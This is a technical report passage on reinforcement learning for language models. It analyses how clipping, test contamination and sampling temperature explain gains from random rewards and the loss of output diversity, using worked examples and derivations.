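Developers had begun to adjust clipping before this analysis existed. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of the same name, raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and called the change Clip-Higher. The paper reports that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. After the change, entropy stayed higher and the sampled answers were more varied. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38% with Clip-Higher, but that gain is too small to mean much on a test of 30 problems.

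They left the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Park and colleagues' results support that choice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with true rewards, removing one limit at a time, and averaged the results of three runs on four tests.

| Clipping | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
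| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper clipping limit helped only when the model had many attempts. Without the limit, entropy rose with random rewards but still fell with true rewards, though more slowly than with the limit. True rewards therefore lower entropy on their own, and clipping adds to the fall.

Clip-Higher soon became common. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used it for prolonged training and reports that it helped retain entropy. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that it reduced the fall in entropy in models already trained to follow instructions, but noted that practitioners had little guidance on setting the limit. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) criticises fixed limits as inflexible.

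### A coin toss that improved mathematics scores

Clipping lowers entropy, but more surprisingly, training on random rewards can also raise accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, giving each rollout a reward of 1 with probability one half. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers by 24.1.

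Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the true ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers included code. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, a shift to 90% code would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and a shift to 100% would have raised it to 60.9%. The increase in code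 can therefore account for at most about half of the 21-point gain, unless training also made the answers within each kind more accurate.

The first version of the paper left the mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which they argue amplifies behaviour that was already likely. The table of limits shows how this could work. A token with a probability above 83% never reaches the upper limit, so clipping never discards its rewards, but it does discard its penalties if the probability falls far enough. Under random rewards, the net effect can only be to raise such a token's probability. If writing code consists mostly of tokens that the model already favours, the model should start to write code more often.

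To test whether the algorithm matters, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards using four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with the two that don't clip, RLOO and REBEL (which approximates the natural gradient). It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and harmed it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO came to favour the one that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE had no such tendency. The toy result supports the clipping explanation. The opposite outcomes from different seeds fit it less well, since a steady bias should push the same model in the same direction each time.

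### Had the model already seen the test?

A different explanation is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem word for word.

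This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. To test whether memorization explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. True rewards improved accuracy steadily, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

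The arithmetic test doesn't isolate memory, however, because long calculations differ from competition problems in many other ways. Writing code that never runs, for example, may help with only one of them. Contamination also doesn't explain why the model changes at all. The ideal update is zero whether or not the model has memorised the answers, so clipping, chance or something else would still have to trigger the retrieval.

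Part of the gain may be recovery from a poor prompt rather than better mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

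### Is the clipping signal strong enough?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Shao and colleagues' settings and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They also derived a bound showing that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction made by the upper limit, and they argue that the model can't learn anything from such a small correction.

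The size comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards and its size therefore measures noise. Over many steps, noise accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady bias accumulates in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would equal it after 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. Chen and colleagues themselves found that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which shows that small corrections add up.

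The figure of 17 also depends on the assumption that every token has a probability of at least one in a million. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the top token's probability could then not exceed about 85%, which is far from true of these models. If the minimum is one in ten million, the same formula no longer guarantees that the unclipped part is larger.

Their training runs are better evidence. Accuracy often improved with clipping switched off, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains, and turning it on could lower accuracy. The improvement without clipping conflicts with the flat curves that Oertell and colleagues got from algorithms that don't clip, and nobody has explained the difference.

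Chen and colleagues also explain why entropy can rise when the rewards are random and there is no clipping. Random steps can change entropy on average even though the steps themselves average to zero. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9, the only other token has 0.1, and a random update moves the log-odds up or down by 1. The first token's probability becomes 0.96 or 0.77, and the entropy changes from 0.325 to 0.166 or 0.542, which average 0.354. For two tokens, Chen and colleagues show that small random steps raise entropy on average if the likelier token's probability is above about 82%, and lower it otherwise.

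They propose that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't, as an alternative to explanations based on clipping or contamination. Their argument uses "damage", the advantage that correct rollouts would receive under true rewards but lose under random ones. If n of G rollouts are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. With 16 rollouts, it is 4 when 8 are correct and 0.94 when 15 are.

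But the damage is also 0.94 when just one rollout is correct, so low damage isn't specific to strong models. The damage equals the entire signal that true rewards would have provided, and a strong model loses little because it had little left to learn. This may explain why training curves fluctuate less for strong models, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

The effect extends beyond Qwen-Math. A Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random-reward training, then collapsed when its gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains, so contamination alone is probably not enough to produce the effect. It is unclear whether contamination is necessary, because Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's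 base and teacher were both contaminated. *Mirage or Method?* similarly concludes that the effect depends on how well a model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k.

### The same rollouts, two different results

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided contamination by using newly generated word problems. The researchers compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training on more selective data. They assigned random rewards to a set of rollouts from each version, then trained both versions on both sets, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates each.

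| Source of rollouts | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even when both learned from the same texts and rewards. Chen and colleagues' argument about the number of correct rollouts can't explain this, because that number was the same for both.

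The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain over 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards therefore gave the later model a chance of a large gain, but the mid-training rollouts gave it a more dependable one, averaging about 12 points even without the best run.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the required answer format, the best of 32 runs raised a later checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model may have learned to follow the instruction more reliably, for instance by reasoning step by step and putting the answer in the required format, since it can't have learned to solve problems from questions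 with no content. That would fit Wu and colleagues' observation about the chat template.

True rewards also worked better on later checkpoints. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Mao and colleagues infer that models acquire abilities before they use them reliably, and that even random updates can sometimes bring out these abilities.

### How to separate the explanations

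All sides accept that random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must depend on something the model had already learned. They also agree that the effect varies greatly between models. When a new training method raises Qwen's scores on MATH-500, its rewards may therefore have contributed little to the gain. Shao et al. and Wu et al. both recommend testing such methods on other model families.

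A better experiment would control contamination instead of inferring it. Researchers could continue training two copies of one OLMo checkpoint on the same data, adding the test problems and their solutions for only one copy. They would then train both copies with random rewards, with and without clipping, and repeat this for a weaker and a stronger checkpoint. Average accuracy should rise only in the clipped runs if clipping is the cause, and only in the copy trained on the test problems if memorization is the cause. If the cause is model strength, the stronger checkpoint should improve in all four combinations of clipping and test data.

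The experiment would need many runs and should report average results as well as the best ones. If final accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, 32 runs per condition would give a standard error of about 2.7 points, small enough to detect an effect as large as the one in *Spurious Rewards*. Rescoring every answer with a checker that accepts any format would show how much of the gain came only from formatting.

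## Training on rollouts sampled at a temperature other than 1

Sampling settings, like clipping, can change a model whatever the rewards are. The forum reply's claim that reinforcement learning would not amplify tokenisation bias assumes that rollouts are sampled from the model at temperature 1 without truncation. Many developers instead raise the temperature to make the rollouts more varied, or truncate the distribution to keep incoherent text out of the training data.

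The effect on the model depends on whether the training program also takes the temperature into account when it computes the update. There are three set-ups:

- **Matched:** the program samples at temperature T and also divides the logits by T when it computes the probabilities for the update.
- **Uncorrected:** the program samples at T but computes the update from the probabilities at T = 1.
- **Corrected:** the program does the same as in the uncorrected set-up, but multiplies each rollout's contribution by an importance weight, the rollout's probability at T = 1 divided by its probability at T.

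The ratio in PPO and GRPO doesn't make this correction. It compares the current policy with a slightly older one, and in the uncorrected set-up both policies' probabilities are computed at T = 1. The ratio therefore starts at exactly 1, whatever temperature the rollouts were sampled at.

### The same temperature in sampling and update

Matched training is on-policy for the tempered model, the distribution q(s) obtained by dividing every logit by T. If all outputs earn the same reward, the expected update is zero, so any tilt from sampling is already present when training starts. In the a/b/c example at T = 0.5, the tempered policy begins with b twice as likely as a. If all three outputs are correct and the model also makes some errors, the natural gradient keeps this ratio at 2 to 1, while the ordinary gradient can enlarge it by drifting towards common answers.

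The trained model may behave quite differently at another temperature. For a single choice between two tokens, odds of R at temperature T become R^(T/T′) at temperature T′. A choice trained to 90% at T = 0.5 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%, at T = 1. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. *Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, trained at T = 1.2 and tested at T = 0.6. If the training was matched, a choice with odds of 9 to 1 during training had odds of 81 to 1 in the test.

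This conversion matters for developers who raise the temperature to preserve variety. The table uses the earlier example of two correct outputs and one wrong one, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at T = 1. It follows exact, ordinary gradient updates, with one logit per output, until the tempered policy reaches 99% accuracy. "Share" is the fraction of correct outputs that give the more common answer.

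| Rollout temperature | Accuracy at that temperature | Share at that temperature | Accuracy at T = 1 | Share at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 91% |
| 1.2 | 99% | 89% | 99.6% | 93% |

Training at T = 1.2 leaves the model with the least variety when it is then sampled at T = 1. A high temperature adds randomness, so the logits have to move further apart before the tempered policy becomes accurate. At T = 0.5, the low temperature already sharpens the policy somewhat, so the logits change less. This toy calculation leaves out sampling, and in practice a higher temperature may help a model find solutions it would otherwise miss.

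Matched training is common. Hugging Face's training library TRL and the open-source program verl both divide the logits by the rollout temperature before they compute probabilities for GRPO's update, so a developer who changes only the temperature setting gets matched training. The practice goes back to early RLHF work by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who used temperatures below 1 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to get better samples from GPT-2. They divided the initial model's logits by the temperature before training, so sampling and training the modified model at temperature 1 was equivalent to using the original model at the lower temperature.

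### Temperature in sampling only

In the uncorrected set-up, the model can learn its own sampling bias. The following derivation, which is original to this report, gives the update's effect on the logit of one token, v, after a given prefix (the text so far). It assumes that every token has its own logit in each context.

Let π_1(v) and π_T(v) be the probabilities of token v at temperatures 1 and T. Let Q(v) be the average reward of rollouts that continue the prefix with v, V the average reward of all rollouts that start with the prefix, and b the baseline.

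1. When the program samples v, the gradient of log π_1(v) with respect to v's own logit is 1 − π_1(v). When it samples any other token, the gradient with respect to v's logit is −π_1(v). The update multiplies this by the rollout's reward minus b.
2. The "1" appears only when the program samples v, which happens with probability π_T(v). It contributes π_T(v) × (Q(v) − b) on average.
3. The −π_1(v) appears whichever token the program samples. It contributes −π_1(v) × (V − b).
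4. Writing Q(v) − b as (Q(v) − V) + (V − b) and adding the two contributions gives the expected change in the logit:

π_T(v) × (Q(v) − V) + (V − b) × (π_T(v) − π_1(v)).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient for the tempered model, up to a constant factor, and favours tokens that lead to better results than the alternatives. The second term moves the model's own distribution towards the tempered one if V is above the baseline and away from it if V is below, regardless of the merits of v. At T = 1 the two distributions are the same, so the second term is zero for every baseline, which is why a baseline normally leaves the expected update unchanged.

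Suppose every output earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. Then Q(v) = V = 1, and the update to the logit of v reduces to π_T(v) − π_1(v). For the three equally likely outputs at T = 0.5, the token that b and c share has probability 0.8 under tempered sampling and 0.667 at T = 1. Its logit rises by 0.133, and the logit for a falls by the same amount. Training therefore makes a less likely even when the model is sampled at T = 1, although a earns the same reward as b and c. If each output were a single token, the logits would not change. In this set-up, the forum reader was right to expect reinforcement learning to make the tokenisation bias worse.

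An average-reward baseline removes the problem at the first token, because V there is the average reward over all rollouts, which equals b. At later tokens, V depends on how well the answer has begun, so it can differ from b. Suppose the next word is one of two synonyms that lead to equal rewards, the model gives the first twice the probability of the second, and the average reward for the prompt is 0.5. The table shows the expected change in the first synonym's logit.

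| Sampling and baseline | After a good start (V = 0.9) | After a poor start (V = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.8, no baseline | +0.034 | +0.004 |
| T = 0.8, baseline 0.5 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| T = 1, with or without baseline | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1.2, no baseline | −0.024 | −0.003 |
| T = 1.2, baseline 0.5 | −0.010 | +0.010 |

With the baseline, sampling at a temperature below 1 sharpens the model's choices after good starts and flattens them after poor ones. A temperature above 1 does the opposite. If good and poor starts are equally common, the sharpening and flattening cancel on average across contexts. They don't cancel in the text the model generates, because training makes good starts more common, so more of that text comes from contexts that low-temperature training has sharpened. The effect weakens as training succeeds, because V after a good start is then barely above the average.

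How far this holds in a large network is uncertain. The network uses the same parameters after good starts and poor ones, so if a preference for one synonym carries over from good starts to poor ones, the opposing updates cancel each other.

### Repeated training on a model's own samples

The second term is easiest to see when there is no reward. Suppose a developer samples text from a model at temperature T, trains the model to imitate that text, and repeats this with the new model. If the imitation is perfect, the new model's probabilities at temperature 1 equal the old model's probabilities at temperature T. Each round raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so n rounds have the same effect as sampling the original model at temperature Tⁿ. Ten rounds at T = 0.8 are equivalent to sampling the original model at temperature 0.107, which is close to greedy decoding.

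| Rounds | Odds after training at T = 0.8 | At T = 1 | At T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | about 640 | 2 | 1.1 |

In the a/b/c example, the shared token starts with odds of exactly 2 to 1 over a. Ten rounds at T = 0.8 would cut a's share of the outputs from 33% to 0.16%, only because of where the tokeniser split the text. The same ten rounds would leave three single-token outputs equally likely. (This assumes unlimited samples. With a finite number, the odds wander at every temperature, including 1.)

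Temperatures above 1 are more harmful than the table suggests, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of improbable tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At T = 1.2, the right token's probability falls to 91% after one round, 59% after two and 23% after three. Each unsuitable token still has a probability below 0.01%, but together they have 77%.

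Rewards sometimes restrain these changes. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the long reasoning of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They started from GRPO and removed the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the baseline. The reward was 1 for a correct answer of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 otherwise. With these changes, the method is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts, with fresh rollouts at every step.

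At T = 1, imitating only successes shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from an average of 10,178 tokens to 2,186. Its accuracy over five mathematics tests was 59.9%, compared with 59.0% before. Its pass@k, with 16 or 64 samples depending on the test, was 73.6%, compared with 73.5% before, so the training didn't noticeably reduce the range of problems the model could solve.

Training failed at both lower and higher temperatures. With rollouts at T = 0.3 or 0.6, the answers became too short, and accuracy declined or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss rose steadily. Zhao and colleagues explain this by proving that rollouts at any temperature other than 1 come from a different distribution than the one being updated. The proof is correct, but it doesn't explain why low and high temperatures fail in different ways. The formula for the uncorrected update explains the difference.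 Without a baseline (b = 0), its second term is V × (π_T(v) − π_1(v)), where V is the chance of success. This term can never change sign, so every step sharpens the model at a low temperature and flattens it at a high one. A flatter model writes less predictable text, which would raise the loss.

The sharpening may also explain the excessive shortening. When Zhao and colleagues compared a successfully shortened model with the original, the two models' predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which open a new line of thought. If such a word is usually the less likely option where it appears, low-temperature training would remove it even where the reasoning needed rechecking. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure those probabilities in the failed runs, so this is a guess.

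Their successful runs weren't strictly on-policy either, because they used top-p sampling with p = 0.95. This excluded the least likely tokens from the rollouts, so with no baseline, the update lowered those tokens' logits after every prefix from which the model sometimes succeeded. The learning rate of 10⁻⁷ probably kept the effect small.

Refreshing the data less often also did harm. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues generated and filtered as many problems as 50 ordinary steps would use, trained the 7-billion-parameter model on them, and repeated this for seven rounds. The answers became only moderately shorter, and accuracy dropped substantially. They attribute this to stale data, since most updates imitated an earlier version of the model.

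Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known case of training on selected samples at a high temperature. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers per prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the model to imitate it. For a model that had already gone through RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3, and they had to readjust it as training progressed. This is also uncorrected training without a baseline, yet it remained stable. Choosing the best of many answers is a much stricter filter than accepting every correct one, and the developers ran only a handful of rounds, whereas Zhao and colleagues updated their model on new samples hundreds of times.

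### Correcting with importance weights

An importance weight removes the bias by multiplying each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's probability at T = 1 divided by its probability under tempered sampling. For the two synonyms at T = 0.8, the likelier word has probability 0.704 instead of 0.667, so its weight is 0.667/0.704 = 0.947. The other word's weight is 0.333/0.296 = 1.126. Each word's sampling probability times its weight equals its probability at T = 1 (for the likelier word, 0.704 × 0.947 = 0.667), so the expected update is the same as with rollouts sampled at T = 1.

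Exact correction adds noise because a complete output's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, and the spread of such products grows quickly with length. The usual measure of this spread is the average squared weight, which is roughly the number of weighted rollouts needed to carry as much information as one ordinary rollout. It is 1 when all weights are equal. For a single choice between the synonyms it is 1.0067, for 100 independent choices of this kind it is 1.9, and for 1,000 it is about 790. Reasoning models regularly write thousands of tokens, so exact correction is impractical for them unless T is very close to 1.

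In *Let It Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that this measure is smallest at T = 1 and grows as T moves away from 1 in either direction. They offer this as a reason why off-policy rollouts make training unstable. But the quantity in the proof is the average squared importance weight, so it describes the noise of the corrected update. The uncorrected update doesn't use these weights, and its problem is bias.

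A common compromise is truncated importance sampling, which caps the weights. The cap limits the noise but brings back part of the bias. If T is below 1, the largest weights belong to the outputs that sampling has made too rare, so capping them restores some of the sharpening. Another compromise is to weight each token separately instead of multiplying the token weights over the whole output. This keeps the weights moderate but ignores the temperature's effect on how often the model reached each prefix.

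### Tokens that sampling excludes

Importance weights cannot correct for a token that is never sampled. In the earlier drinks example, top-k sampling with k = 2 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.625, 0.375 and 0. "Tea" and "coffee" each get a weight of 0.8, but "milk" has no rollouts to weight. The table gives the expected change in each logit when every rollout earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. These changes would all be zero if the update were unbiased.

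| Treatment of the excluded token | tea | coffee | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.200 |
| Importance weights | +0.100 | +0.060 | −0.160 |
| Same exclusion in the update | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Importance weights remove only a fifth of the error here. As with temperature, subtracting an average-reward baseline b multiplies these numbers by V − b, so the excluded tokens lose probability after good starts and regain some of it after poor ones.

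The last row uses a truncation mask. During sampling, the program records which tokens it excluded at each step. When it computes the update, it leaves out the same tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so training is on-policy for the truncated model. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), an open-weight model, calls this method Keep Sampling Mask. The model's developers wanted truncation because it keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets, but they found that the resulting mismatch between sampling and update made training unstable. According to the report, combining top-p sampling with the mask kept the model's language consistent during training.

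A mask gives the model no training signal about the excluded tokens. Training won't lower the logit of "milk" if it was a poor choice, so the model will still write it sometimes when someone samples without truncation. Nor will training raise the logit if "milk" was a good choice.

The mask takes some storage because the set of excluded tokens differs from step to step. Without it, dividing the logits by T corrects for the temperature but not for top-p truncation.

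### What temperature experiments found

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed set of benchmark scores, in *T1*. They first trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate worked solutions that included mistakes and corrections, then applied reinforcement learning with 64 rollouts per problem. The baseline for each rollout was the average reward of the others. All runs used top-p at 0.95, and one also used min-p, which here removed tokens less than 5% as probable as the top token. The first row shows the model before reinforcement learning.

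| Rollout sampling | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.2% | 10.3% | 28.5% |
| T = 0.9 | 78.2% | 19.1% | 32.0% |
| T = 1.1 | 84.6% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| T = 1.2 | 86.4% | 29.3% | 38.6% |
| T = 1.3 | 84.6% | 24.3% | 36.4% |
| T = 1.2 with min-p | 78.8% | 11.5% | 31.6% |

Accuracy peaks at T = 1.2, although the small differences between 1.1 and 1.2 could be due to chance. Hou and colleagues give no score for T = 1, but they report that training at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. They suggest that once a model at low temperature starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, it hardly ever samples a coherent answer from which it could recover.

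The min-p run lost nearly the whole gain, and the researchers saw more repetition in it. Uncorrected truncation could cause this, since it makes the excluded tokens even less likely after good starts, and a model stuck in a loop can only get out by sampling an unlikely token.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose training failed at T = 1.2. The baseline may explain the difference. Without a baseline, a high temperature flattens the model's distribution after every prefix that can lead to success. With one, it flattens the distribution after good prefixes and sharpens it after poor ones, so the tail of unsuitable tokens doesn't grow everywhere at once. Hou and colleagues also gave a reward of −1 for repetition, garbled text and overlong answers, which directly counteracts the tail's growth. But it isn't clear that Hou and colleagues left the temperature uncorrected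 in training. Their formulas contain no temperature, which suggests they did, but papers often omit it even when the program applies it. If their program did apply it, there was no flattening term.

*Scaling Up RL* compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 at two stages of a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Near the beginning, training at 0.6 was unstable, and both the reward and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell. At 1.2 the reward started lower, because sampling at a higher temperature produces more mistakes, but it rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. The higher temperature also worked better late in training, contrary to the conventional intuition that a low temperature suits a model that is already strong. The researchers caution that the result may depend on the model.

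The training software was verl, so the temperature was probably matched. If so, the advantage of T = 1.2 can't come from the second term of the formula, and better exploration is the more likely reason. Suppose that at T = 1 a model has a 10% chance of picking the only method that works. That chance is 2.5% at T = 0.6 and 13.8% at T = 1.2. The model learns nothing from a problem if none of its rollouts uses the working method. The NVIDIA runs began with 16 rollouts per problem, and the chance that at least one of 16 uses it is 33% at T = 0.6, 81% at T = 1 and 91% at T = 1.2.

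A higher temperature raised entropy at the start and delayed its collapse, but entropy still declined throughout training. This is expected in matched training, because the added randomness lowers reward and the model can remove it by moving its logits further apart. The NVIDIA researchers therefore combined T = 1.2 with a looser upper clipping limit and a weak KL penalty, and from time to time replaced the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

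None of these comparisons separates the effect of exploration from the bias of an uncorrected update. A developer could separate them by training two copies of a model on rollouts sampled at T = 1.2, one with matched temperature and one without correction, and keeping the problems, rewards and baseline the same. If exploration matters, both copies should improve on a run at T = 1. If the flattening after good starts matters, only the uncorrected copy should keep more variety in its correct answers when both are sampled at T = 1.

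### Changing the temperature within a rollout

Yang and colleagues argue that the sampling temperature should change over the course of an answer, because the first tokens determine the approach and variety is most valuable there, while randomness in later tokens mostly introduces errors. To test this, they let answers from a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 branch at different points and took a majority vote among the branches. The votes were more accurate when answers branched early than when they branched late.

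The paper also claims that, by a theorem of information theory, expected next-token entropy must fall from each position to the next. This isn't true in general. A model that always starts with the same token but varies the second has higher entropy at the second position than at the first. Average entropy does fall in the paper's measurements on one model, which is enough for the method.

The method, called Exploratory Annealed Decoding, samples the token at position t with temperature

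T_t = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min),

where T_max is 1.2 and d controls how slowly the temperature falls. For models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, T_min was 0.1. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they raised it to 0.8, because lower values led the model to write plausible but wrong solutions. The value of d starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, to keep up with longer answers. Putting these numbers into the formula for the small models gives the following schedule.

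| Training step | d | Temperature falls below 1 after | Temperature reaches 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 tokens | 19 tokens |
| 100 | 525 | 96 tokens | 390 tokens |
| 500 | 2,525 | 460 tokens | 1,870 tokens |

Answers could be up to 3,072 tokens long, so at the beginning of training, almost all of a long answer came from nearly greedy decoding. The high-temperature phase lasted only a few words, and even fewer in practice, because the program held the temperature at 1 for the opening tokens, where models tend to write stock phrases. The schedule changes both the temperature within each answer and the average temperature over training, so a comparison with fixed temperatures can't show which change helps.

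Yang and colleagues trained with the method, both with capped importance weights and without importance weights, and compared it with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. They judged each model by the best and the worst of 16 answers to a problem. Without importance weights, the method did better than every fixed temperature on the best of 16, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. On the worst of 16, it did better only with the weights. A run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without importance weights became unstable.

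The instability makes sense because the two distributions are so far apart. At T = 0.1, the more likely synonym has a probability of 99.9%, compared with 67% at T = 1. The second term of the formula is then about nine times as large as at T = 0.8, so each uncorrected update sharpens or flattens the model much more.

Part of the benefit came from sampling alone. When Yang and colleagues sampled from untrained Qwen2.5 models with the same kind of temperature schedule and took a majority vote, accuracy was higher than with a fixed temperature for most numbers of samples. Better rollouts give the algorithm more correct answers to reinforce. The advantage in training also shrank when they increased the number of rollouts per problem to 16, which is expected if extra rollouts find the same solutions as a better schedule. They call all the differences significant, but they computed the error bars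 by resampling each trained model's test answers. Results could vary more if the training were repeated with other random seeds.

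## How far reinforcement learning explains the sameness of chatbot output

Comparisons of training stages show that several kinds of training make a language model's answers more alike, and that reinforcement learning is often not the largest cause. The earlier post that popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models attributed one model's behaviour to reinforcement learning, but OpenAI had not trained that model with reinforcement learning.

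### The text-davinci-002 episode

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When its author, known as janus, asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", the replies were almost identical, even at a sampling temperature of 1. They said that there was no single answer and that people had to decide for themselves. The model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. If janus changed a sentence partway through a reply, the text usually drifted back to the same ending.

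When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on other numbers. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about bugs, and raising it to 1.9 turned them into nonsense. *Mysteries of mode collapse* concluded that the training had done more than lower the model's effective temperature. The random-number results support this, because changing the temperature never alters the order of the numbers by probability, and text-davinci-002's order was apparently unrelated to davinci's.

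Eleven days later, janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. OpenAI then released a description of its method, FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation) on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and identifies the next model, text-davinci-003, as the one OpenAI trained with PPO and a reward model.

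FeedME is closer to reinforcement learning than the correction suggests. If a model imitates only its own top-rated outputs, each output's probability is multiplied by its chance of getting a top rating, then rescaled. If one style gets the top rating of 7 20% of the time and another gets it 10% of the time, a single round doubles the odds of the first relative to the second. RLHF may also have influenced the model indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", but did not say how OpenAI had trained them.

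In March 2023, another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, measured next-token entropy on prompts that asked for a random number. It compared text-davinci-002 and the RLHF model text-davinci-003 with their base model, code-davinci-002. The RLHF model did not converge on 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. The post also revisited a story in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave. The older davinci model wrote a departure in six of ten completions, but these were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and a low temperature makes any model's outputs more alike.

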